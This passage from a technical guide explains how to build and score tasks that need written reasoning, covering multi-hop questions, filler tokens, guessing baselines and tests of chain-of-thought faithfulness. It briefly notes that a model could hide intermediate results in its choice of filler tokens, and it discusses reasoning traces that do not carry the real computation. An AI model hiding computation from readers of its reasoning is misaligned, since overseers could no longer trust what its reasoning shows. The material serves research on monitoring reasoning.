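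Written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush repeated the test with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, so memorised answers do not explain the gains. The extra tokens may account for part of the effect, since He and colleagues point to studies in which filler tokens reproduced some of the gains of written reasoning.

Depth cannot be the only reason the model's direct answers were poor, because it failed on nearly half of the GSM8K problems with a single step. It did almost as well on problems with two or three steps.

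## Build a multi-hop question set

A multi-hop question chains facts that the model learned in training. For example, a model asked to name the element whose atomic number equals Mozart's age at death has to recall that Mozart died at 35 and then that element 35 is bromine. Researchers call the intermediate result, here 35, the bridge entity.

Unlike a pointer-chasing prompt, a multi-hop question contains none of the facts, so the model has to recall each one from its weights. This makes both right and wrong answers harder to interpret. A wrong answer may only reflect a missing fact, such as how old Mozart was. The model may also get the question right without using the bridge, if a text in its training data already connected the first entity with the final answer.

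The usual measure of the difficulty is the compositionality gap, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Ofir Press and colleagues. It leaves out questions whose single facts the model doesn't know:

gap = two-hop questions answered wrongly despite knowing both facts / all two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts.

Suppose a model knows both facts for 80 out of 100 questions and correctly answers 32 of those 80 without written reasoning. Its gap is 48/80, or 60%. In a task that requires written reasoning, the gap should be close to 100% when the model answers directly and close to zero when it writes out its reasoning.

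### What recall adds to the difficulty

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder multi-hop questions are when models must recall the facts, by giving them the same kind of chain with and without the facts in the prompt. They took chains of one to six hops from Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations that each have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. In one version, the model had to recall the facts, and the researchers counted only chains whose facts it had learned. In the other, the prompt stated the facts using invented names, along with 16 decoy chains.

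With reasoning switched off, the three main models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37 to 64% when they had to recall them. At four hops, Kimi got 81% right with the facts in the prompt, while no model got more than 12% right from memory.

A third version stated the facts using real names. Accuracy at six hops was 36 to 71%, compared with 4 to 29% with invented names. Real names let the model draw on what it already knows, so a designer who puts facts in the prompt should invent the names.

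Recall may be difficult partly because of where the model stores facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites evidence that transformers hold each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If layer 20 supplies Mozart's age at death and layer 10 holds the list of elements, the model gets the number 35 too late to look up the element. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the wrong order. A table in the prompt avoids this problem because the model can attend to it at any layer.

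### Correct answers that skip a hop

A multi-hop question might be "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could answer correctly without working out the year, because her name probably appears near "United States" many times in its training data, and the United States is a good guess for any question about a country.

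*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this problem was in an older question set about celebrities. The celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus for 85% of the questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country.

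They then built a set called SOCRATES to avoid such shortcuts. They started with about 100,000 candidate questions and removed any whose first entity and answer appeared together in at least one of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. The documents came from six public corpora, which stood in for training data because AI companies rarely publish theirs.

Detkov and colleagues used a filter that needs fewer resources. It drops a chain if Wikidata directly links any two entities that are not adjacent in the chain, or if an entity's name appears inside the name of an earlier entity. The filter misses connections that exist only in ordinary text.

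A second test checks for guessing. Yang and colleagues asked each question again without the first entity, replacing "Scarlett Johansson", for example, with "the person". If the model still answered correctly, it might have been guessing. They excluded such a question only if the model had also answered the full version correctly. This removes some successes but keeps the failures, which lowers the score slightly. A designer can avoid this bias by excluding the question whether or not the model answered the full version correctly.

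These are the results for the two best of the 41 models they tested:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | GPT-4o, direct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall, so for this model the task came close to the two-sided standard. But questions with a year as the bridge make up 96% of SOCRATES, so the overall score barely reflects how well the models did on the few questions with a country. A designer should report accuracy for each type of bridge. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together.

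Average accuracy was about three times as high on a set with the same mix of question types but no filters against shortcuts.

Some of the remaining successes were real. Yang and colleagues also studied OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all its training text in order. It answered 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly at some point in training, although the first entity and the answer had never appeared together. In 12 of those cases, it learned the single facts before the combined answer.

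A set of famous examples is much less informative. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters correctly recalled nearly all the individual facts and answered 11 to 14 of the combined questions. But almost any text about the Eiffel Tower mentions Paris, so a model can produce this answer without first identifying France.

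The wrong answers are more useful, because the models often gave the bridge, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This suggests that they completed the first hop and then stopped, so the designer should count these errors separately.

Three other shortcuts are easy to overlook:

- **A familiar description can work as a name.** "The 17th US president" is such a common way to refer to Andrew Johnson that a question about his birthday has only one real hop. Yang and colleagues excluded universities like the University of Washington for a similar reason, because the name gives away the country. If a small, old model answers many of the questions, the designer should look for phrases like these.
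- **Repeated relations can cancel or merge.** The element whose atomic number equals the atomic number of oxygen is oxygen. A father's father is a grandfather, and the model may have learned who he is as a single fact. Using each relation only once per question prevents both problems.
- **A common answer can be a good guess.** No answer should be correct for more than 5% of the questions. The same limit should apply to the bridge, because a model that can guess the bridge only has to look up the last fact. Bürger and colleagues' stricter limit of 0.01 requires a relation with more than 100 roughly equally common answers.

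Publishing the questions with their answers creates another shortcut, because later models may train on them. It is safer to publish the program that generates the questions and keep the finished set private.

### Failures with other causes

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of hops, the simplest being that it hasn't learned one of the facts. The designer should ask about each hop separately, without allowing written reasoning, and keep only the questions for which the model answers every hop correctly. The designer has to repeat this for each model, so two models may end up with different questions. To compare two models, Yang and colleagues used only questions for which both had learned the facts.

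Invented facts seem to solve several problems, because no existing training text can contain the answer. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of facts about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts. For 450 chains, the training examples also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written reasoning, to teach the models to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

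The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The researchers then tried to correct the order in which the facts were stored by training the lower layers on the marriages and the higher layers on the birthplaces. They also trained a middle layer to represent the bridge. Neither change helped, so storing the facts in the right order was not enough.

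Models can still combine separately learned facts without writing, as another experiment shows. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on only the first fact of each chain, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. The second fact was real, such as who created that language. The model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts, so it succeeded on roughly three in ten of the questions for which it had both facts. Accuracy also rose above zero when both facts were invented but appeared together in one training document or in the prompt.

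Balesni and colleagues think the model may learn "Hay" in one form as the answer to a question about Russ and in another form as the subject of a question. The form the first lookup produces may not work as the input to the second. They do not know why a single real fact is enough to avoid this problem.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in small models (at most 774 million parameters) that they trained from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled about 97% of single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born.

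The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose to as much as 76% for those people but never exceeded 2% for people who appeared only in single-fact biographies. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

Invented facts can therefore meet the two-sided standard, as they nearly did for the models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned. But a model may fail to answer directly because of how it learned the facts, and further training could change that without adding layers. Facts the model learned naturally are better for testing serial depth.

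### Join the facts with numbers

Numbers make it easy to join natural facts that rarely appear together. One set of questions starts with a fact that is a number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies another element, a state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. A further hop can ask for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

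No question uses the same type of hop twice, and the most common answer to each type is correct less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly with written reasoning, so missing knowledge and unclear wording cannot explain most of its failures when it answered without written reasoning.

These are the best direct-answer scores for three models of different ages:

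| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini achieved their scores with the help of filler tokens. Without them, Gemini reached 46% and 18%. At four hops, every model was at or near chance.

Gemini's accuracy fell more steeply at four hops than a constant proportional loss per hop would produce. It fell by a little over two fifths from two hops to three, and another cut of that size would have left about 19% at four hops. One would expect a sudden drop like this if the model ran out of layers, although the four-hop questions also used a somewhat different mix of facts.

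Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because the tester could not switch off its reasoning. Instead, the tester wrote the start of Gemini's reply and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. If the service sometimes hid reasoning, the scores would be too high, but Gemini would then probably have done better at four hops than it did.

Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a version of the two-hop questions with more familiar facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. A ten-point difference between two question sets is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the number of hops.

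### Add the facts instead of chaining them

A model may fail a two-hop question because recalling two facts at once is hard, or because it has to recall them in order. A designer can separate these causes by asking for a sum. To add Mozart's age at death to the atomic number of tungsten, a model can recall 35 and 74 in parallel and add them to get 109. Adding N facts takes one round of recall, whereas chaining N facts takes N rounds.

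Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of such two-fact sums directly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0%. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The harder questions used the same kinds of facts, except that none of the numbers to be added were atomic numbers. Adding one lookup that depended on the sum thus lowered accuracy by 78 percentage points for Opus and 53 for Gemini.

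Gemini had some success recalling even six facts at once. When asked to add six facts together, it came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although half of the totals were above 288. A designer should therefore record how far off each answer is, as well as whether it is exactly right.

Recalling facts in parallel is thus fairly easy for strong models, and the models that Detkov and colleagues tested had no trouble following two links in a prompt. Models seem to struggle when they have to use one recalled fact to recall another. The two comparisons used different models, so designers should run both on the model they plan to test.

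The sums need a control of their own, because addition can fail too. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 on three kinds of questions, without filler tokens:

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add a recalled fact to a number in the prompt | 54% |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% |
| Give the last letter of a state's capital, or a similar two-hop answer | 61% |

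The comparison here unfairly favors chaining over adding, because the chaining questions have only 26 letters to choose from and involve no arithmetic. When Brauer and colleagues examined the model's activations during two-fact sums with filler, they could read both facts even when the answer was wrong. They could not find the sum in those cases, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. Asking for 35 + 74 with both numbers in the prompt would show how much of the loss comes from the addition.

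### Two hops are no longer enough

Newer models can answer longer chains directly. One series of questions for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol starts with Belgrade. The model has to recall which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe Belgrade by its position on the Danube, then the Danube as the river that flows through Ulm, and finally Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

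| Starting point | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The tester made up the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens. However, each row shows one question asked 20 or 50 times, which is weak evidence about other questions of the same length. The series also breaks the 5% rule, because most surnames have four to nine letters and a model could guess the element about one time in six. Astra's 20% on the longest version may be no better than guessing, but its scores on the shorter versions are far too high to be guesses.

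If Astra uses looping, that may be part of the reason. A looped model can find the bridge in a late layer, then look up the next fact in an early layer on the next loop. Experiments with small looped transformers support this explanation, although those models still combined facts imperfectly. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to its greater general intelligence, not to looping.

A two-hop question therefore no longer forces a leading model to write out its reasoning, and four or five hops may be too few for Astra. Astra also answered every item in a lookup benchmark of up to ten hops, so a pointer-chasing test for a model like this should start well above four. Older and smaller models may need far fewer hops. In Detkov and colleagues' experiments, accuracy from memory at six hops was only 2 to 6%.

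Factual chains are hard to lengthen. A ten-hop question needs ten different relations, each with exactly one answer, and the wording soon becomes difficult to follow. A model is also less likely to know every fact in a longer chain. If it knows 97% of the facts, it will know all the facts in a six-hop chain about 83% of the time, but in a ten-hop chain only about 74% of the time. Questions with unknown facts can be found by testing every hop separately, but removing them leaves a smaller question set.

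If the only aim is to make written reasoning necessary, a table of invented links is easier to extend than a set of factual questions. A factual set is more useful for tracking how much a new model can work out from its own knowledge before it writes anything. For that purpose, the set should include questions with two, three, four, six and eight hops, along with questions that ask for the sum of the same numbers of facts.

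## Measure accuracy without written reasoning

If the model manages to write out some reasoning during a test of direct answers, its score is too high and the task looks easier than it is. A poor prompt makes the score too low, so the task seems to need written reasoning when it doesn't. The designer therefore has to block written reasoning but help the model in every other way.

### Block written reasoning

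Asking for a direct answer does not reliably prevent written reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) asked 29 models for the final answer alone. On GSM8K, the average model wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of the questions, and 63% of these long answers contained a reasoning step. Models told not to show any working "under any circumstances" still gave long answers about a third of the time.

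The researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply (prefilling) and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition maths problems, written reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with requested answers, but by 16.0 points compared with forced ones.

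The simplest way to block written reasoning is to set a short output limit. Kurtulush allowed 32 tokens for a GSM8K answer, but points out that this still gives the model 32 forward passes, and a model can fit "17 × 3 = 51, 51 + 8 = 59" within the limit. A limit can also cut off a model that starts with a polite sentence, so the designer should count unfinished replies separately from wrong ones.

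Allowing only one token closes this gap if every possible answer is a single token. The model may still use that token for "The" or a formatting mark, but prefilling "Answer:" usually prevents this. For Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason before it answers, Brauer and colleagues prefilled an empty reasoning section so that the model continued as if it had finished thinking.

Prefilling can disrupt a model that isn't used to it, as happened with one of the models Ariel and colleagues tested. Many services also no longer permit it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) could not use it with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5.

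### When the model reasons anyway

A service may also generate reasoning that the user never sees. Most services report how many reasoning tokens a reply used, and the designer should check that this number is zero. Because the count comes from the provider, it also helps to include some items that no model could plausibly answer in one pass, such as a list of 500 A5 updates. Correct answers to these items show that the model is still generating hidden reasoning.

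According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. A designer can instead choose the lowest reasoning setting, add worked examples that contain only answers, and look for replies without reasoning. Deciding how to handle the replies that do contain reasoning is harder.

Discarding the replies that contain written reasoning inflates the score, because models tend to reason on the harder items, which leaves the easier ones. Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to count before answering arithmetic problems. It wrote out reasoning in 61% of its replies, and 67% of the remaining answers were correct. When the researchers prefilled the counting and the start of the answer, the model almost never wrote out reasoning, and its accuracy was 57%.

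Marking such replies as wrong has the opposite effect. If a share r of the replies contains reasoning and the model gets a share a of the others right, its direct accuracy lies between

(1 − r) × a and (1 − r) × a + r.

Opus 4.5's accuracy without written reasoning could be anywhere from 26% to 87%, a range too wide to be useful. If only 2% of replies contain reasoning, the range is two points wide, which may be acceptable. If a model often reasons and the service allows neither prefilling nor switching reasoning off, an outsider can't properly measure the accuracy of its direct answers.

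### Answer through the choice of language

*Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) tests whether models can reason before writing their first word. One item tells the model to answer an unrelated question in a language other than English, such as German, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model has to compare the sums before it starts writing, because its first word shows which language it has chosen. The benchmark has 4,000 items of this kind, on subjects from arithmetic to social reasoning, and limits replies to 10 tokens. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-4.5 had the highest accuracy, about 75%.

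The correct language was never English, so a model could score 100% by ignoring the problem and always choosing the other language. To check for this, Hagendorff and Fabi tested the models on 800 items where English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. If a model only followed a fixed preference, its scores on the two versions would add up to about 100%. The models' average scores add up to well over that, so most of them were doing more than following a preference. Hagendorff and Fabi still could not rule out other shortcuts.

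A designer who borrows this method should make English correct for a random half of the items. The guessing baseline is then 50%, which makes the test less sensitive. With 300 items, guessing can easily produce any score from 44% to 56%. The method also doesn't work for models with hidden reasoning, which can choose a language before they reply. Hagendorff and Fabi excluded such models.

### Help the model succeed

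After preventing the model from writing out its reasoning, the designer should try to get the highest score possible. Worked examples in the prompt can raise the score a lot. Qwen3.5-397B got none of Baherwani and colleagues' four-digit multiplications right when the prompt contained only the question, but 90.6% right when it also contained ten solved examples. A designer who ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that the model could not multiply without writing.

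The examples should contain only questions and answers, in the same format as the real item. They also discourage written reasoning. In Ariel and colleagues' experiment, five examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 44% to 4%. Examples can therefore look harmful if models are still free to reason in writing. When the researchers only requested direct answers, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points because the models stopped working the problems out in writing. With forced answers, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

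Repeating the problem is another easy way to help the model, because it can reread the beginning after seeing the end. Filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer, give the model extra positions to compute on without adding information.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested both on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. Each prompt included ten worked examples and asked for an immediate answer. For Anthropic's models, he also prefilled the response with "Answer:".

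| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Count from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |

On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included either five copies of the problem or a count to 300. The extra tokens seem to cause the gain, since accuracy was 50.4% when Greenblatt included the filler without explaining it, but only 45.8% when he announced filler in the prompt and left it out.

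Filler had a larger effect on the multi-hop questions joined by numbers, raising Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a chained-equation task rose from 31% to 61%.

The best filler varies by model, and the wrong filler can greatly reduce accuracy. Counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the arithmetic problems but raised it on the competition problems. A list of animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero, partly because the model stopped using the short answer format. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), extra tokens raised the scores of smaller open models on multiple-choice exams by up to 12 points, but more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered the scores of all but one of them.

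A reasonable set of prompts to try is the question alone, two, five and ten copies of the question, and the question with filler that counts to 30, 100 and 300. Each prompt should include at least ten worked examples. The filler has to come after the question, since Brauer and colleagues found no gain when they put it before.

Fine-tuning on direct answers is the most demanding attempt and the hardest to interpret. Even if it succeeds, the original model may still need to write, though a later model that has practised the task may not. A failure may only mean that the training was poor. Kurtulush cites an early experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems after training with written steps and only 5.2% after training on final answers alone. Gradually removing the written steps during training has worked far better for multiplication, so a designer with the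 budget should try that too. Baherwani and colleagues could not train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler in a way that lasted into testing.

### Why filler can help

Older models did not benefit from filler. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and saw no improvement. A year later, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with special training on problems whose steps could run in parallel. Claude 3 Opus was the first model Greenblatt tested that gained measurably from repeats without such training.

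The newer results seem to conflict with theoretical work by He and colleagues, who conclude that computation without content does not help on serial tasks, and that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens. But filler adds width to the computation without adding depth. Counting to 300 gives the model hundreds of extra positions, but each has the same number of layers as before, and no result can travel from the top layer back to the bottom.

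This is still true if the model writes the filler itself, one forward pass per token. The only thing that re-enters at the bottom is a dot or the next number in the count, and neither carries any information about the problem. (A model that could choose its filler freely might hide a result in the choice.)

Filler can therefore help when a problem fits within one forward pass but the model needs more token positions to work in. Greenblatt's arithmetic problems have at most seven dependent operations, far fewer than the number of layers in a large model. When Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3's internal computation on chained equations, the intermediate results appeared across the layers in the same order with and without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. On A5 products, by contrast, Qwen3 models stayed at chance accuracy when filler replaced their written reasoning.

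Extra width can still let a model complete more nominal steps if the task has a parallel shortcut. Pointer doubling, for example, is easier when the prompt repeats the table. A pointer-chasing task might therefore need written reasoning when the table appears once but not when it appears five times.

Researchers don't yet know exactly what the extra positions do. In one experiment, Brauer and colleagues copied the model's internal state at the filler positions from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, so the filler positions held information about that question. But when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, Qwen3-235B kept nearly all of its gain of about four points on multiplication, so the filler positions can't have been processing the problem in that case. The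 researchers suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the model may use them to process several answers at once, but nobody has tested these explanations directly.

Greenblatt's results also don't show whether filler helped with anything except the arithmetic in his problems. Filler probably can help with other tasks, because DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70% with it on questions that involve no arithmetic, such as what the last letter of a state's capital is.

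### Decide whether a score is just guessing

Suppose the model gets none of 300 items right. Its true accuracy could still be slightly above zero. The 95% upper bound is the accuracy at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a model answers no items correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its accuracy is approximately 3 divided by the number of items. Meeting Bürger and colleagues' limit of 0.01 takes at least 299 items with no correct answers. The items should all be different, since asking one question 300 times measures accuracy only on that question.

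Guessing alone will often produce some correct answers. In He and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments, the highest score on A5 products without written reasoning was six out of 200. Each guess has a 1 in 60 chance of being correct, so guessing would give 3.3 correct answers on average, and six or more about 12% of the time. A score of six is therefore consistent with guessing, particularly because it was the highest of many scores.

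Six correct answers out of 200 don't prove that the model was guessing. The 95% interval is about 1.4% to 6.4% (by Wilson's method, which works well for small proportions), so the true accuracy could be almost four times the baseline. With 17 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval is 1.1% to 2.7%. The designer should set the highest acceptable accuracy in advance, for example twice the baseline, and then use enough items to bring the upper end of the interval below that limit.

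Trying many prompts can also make a useless one look effective by chance. If 20 prompts are all equally useless and each has a 5% chance of looking better than guessing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The designer should choose the best prompt on one set of items and measure its accuracy on a new set.

When comparing two prompts, it is better to test both on the same items and look at the items whose results changed. Brauer and colleagues' filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on two-fact sums by only about three points. But they used the same 1,500 questions for both prompts, so they could show that the gain was very unlikely to be due to chance.

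### Sweep the number of steps

The next stage is to measure both conditions at several lengths, doubling the number of steps each time. The table below shows made-up results for a pointer-chasing task with 200 words and 300 items per length. The guessing baseline is 0.5%.

| Hops | Direct answer, best prompt | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 61% | 99% |
| 8 | 12% | 98% |
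| 16 | 1.0% | 97% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 94% |
| 64 | 0.7% | 88% |

The designer should plot both columns on one chart, with hops on a doubling scale, error bars on every point and a horizontal line at the baseline. The accuracy of direct answers falls to the baseline at 16 hops and stays there. Sixteen hops would be enough for this model, but 32 leave a margin of one doubling in case a better prompt improves the direct answers. Using 64 would double the margin but lower accuracy with written reasoning by another six points. If 94% accuracy at 32 hops is too low, the designer should first try a clearer layout, since the model makes an error in about one of every 500 steps.

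The designer should repeat the whole prompt search at the chosen length, because the prompt that works best at four hops, where the model can nearly do the task, may not work best at 32.

If accuracy stays flat and well above the baseline as steps are added, the model probably isn't following the steps. Hagendorff and Fabi made the sums in some of their items steadily larger, found that GPT-4o mini's accuracy dropped by only 9.9%, and suspected that the model was using a shortcut. It had to reject a wrong total that was about 20% too high or too low, and a rough estimate is enough for that, however large the numbers are.

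### Run simple shortcut solvers

Before paying for thousands of model calls, the designer can look for shortcuts with a few short programs. Each program sees the same items as the model and tries to answer them without following the steps:

| Task | Programs to try |
|---|---|
| Pointer chasing | Name the commonest word on the right; name a word with no outgoing link; count k rows down; follow the links backwards |
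| State tracking | Apply only the last few updates; ignore the updates that name no relevant object; use only the number of swaps |
| Long calculation | Give the commonest result; try every possible value before the last line and pick the likeliest outcome; add all the numbers with their signs |
| Multi-hop questions | Give the commonest answer for the type of question; answer with the first name removed |

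The multi-hop programs need a language model to supply the answers, but the others take only a few lines of code.

The best program's score replaces the theoretical guessing baseline. If the task has 100 possible answers but one program gets 4% right, a model that scores 4% may have done no serial work. If a program gets 30% right, the designer should fix the generator instead of raising the baseline.

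A small transformer trained on questions and final answers can find patterns that nobody thought to program. If it beats the baseline on new items at the chosen length, the task has a shortcut. Failure to beat the baseline is only weak evidence that there is no shortcut, because small transformers trained this way have failed even on tasks that a single layer can solve.

### Repeat the test for every new model

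A result applies only to the model, service and settings tested. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, with no repeats or filler, GPT-4 scored 10.5%, Claude Opus 4 scored 44.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2%. Baherwani and colleagues used similar problems and measured 23.2% for GPT-5.2 and 99.8% for GPT-5.5. They couldn't prefill answers for either model and discarded replies that contained reasoning, so both scores may be too high. If even part of the increase is real, a task that forces one version to rely on written reasoning may not force the next version to do so.

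Accuracy also depends on the service running the model. With the same ten examples and the same problems, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on the researchers' own machines and 99.3% through a commercial service. Changing the provider is therefore a reason to retest, as is changing the model version or reasoning setting.

Retesting takes little work if the designer keeps the item generator, the prompts and the scoring script. The generator should produce new items for each retest, in case the old ones have ended up in training data. The designer should also retry filler and repeated copies of the problem, even if they didn't help the previous model. Neither improved GPT-4o's accuracy, but ten copies of the problem raised GPT-5.2's by eight points. If the accuracy of direct answers has risen above the baseline, the designer can double the number of steps and rerun the sweep, as long as the model still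 solves the longer items in writing.

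## Test whether the written steps carry the calculation

A model can fail every direct-answer test and still make little use of what it writes. It may need the extra tokens only for the additional computation they allow, as when filler raised some direct-answer scores. It may also find the answer after a few steps and then keep writing. To rule out both, the designer has to change the written reasoning and check how the answer responds.

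In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after a trial answer first matched the final one. Even on GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues could save 30% of the tokens at similar accuracy by stopping the models as soon as a probe predicted the answer with high confidence.

One check needs no intervention, because the item generator records every correct intermediate result and a short program can compare these with what the model wrote. A right answer after a wrong step suggests that the answer did not depend on that step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a model trained to solve synthetic grade-school problems. As the problems got longer, the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% to 31.6%. None of these cases were due to arithmetic errors, so a program that checked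 only the arithmetic would have missed them.

### The interventions

Most of the tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper altered a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

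In the same study, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more often on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, than on any other set except the algebra problems. Yet written reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, from 42 to 43%. An answer that changes when the reasoning is cut short therefore doesn't prove that the task needs written reasoning, so the direct-answer test is still necessary.

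| Intervention | What the model still has | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the reasoning | The question and some irrelevant text | Whether the content matters |
| Cut it short | The early steps | How much the model can finish in one pass |
| Shuffle the sentences | Every statement, in random order | Whether the model can find the answer among them |
| Shuffle the tokens | The same tokens, without their arrangement | Whether the tokens alone are enough |
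| Change one value | A different intermediate result | Whether the answer follows from that result |

A designer who erases the reasoning has to choose how much filler to put in its place. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "...", citing evidence that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. But a single "..." also removes the extra token positions, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either the positions or the content. The designer should therefore also test filler as long as the original text, which keeps the positions. If accuracy falls to the guessing baseline in both tests, the extra positions alone are not enough for the model to solve the task.

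After the first four interventions, the model should have to answer immediately, because if it can keep writing, it can rebuild whatever the experimenter removed.

### Results on competition mathematics

He and colleagues applied the first four interventions to Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems a year.

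Erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500. For Qwen3-32B, it lowered accuracy by 0.82 on the 2024 AIME and 0.69 on the 2025 AIME. Four ways of erasing the reasoning gave results within 0.11 of each other. The models still solved 13 to 33% of MATH-500 without their reasoning, so that benchmark does not meet the two-sided standard.

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045. By the time the model stops reasoning, at least one sentence usually gives the answer, and the model only has to find it. He et al. prove more generally that a shallow circuit must be able to read the answer from the question and the finished reasoning, because the model produces its answer in one more forward pass. The sentences were shuffled after the model had done the serial work of writing them, so the result doesn't show that the order of the steps is unimportant.

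Shuffling the tokens did as much damage as erasing them. Accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 0.333 on MATH-500, even though the correct answer still appeared somewhere in 33 to 45% of the shuffled texts. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order, which the model can't do in one pass. A simpler possible explanation is that thousands of scrambled tokens are too unlike normal reasoning for the model to use at all.

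When the researchers cut the reasoning short, accuracy closely tracked whether the answer was already there. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME:

| Reasoning kept | Accuracy | Kept part already contains the answer |
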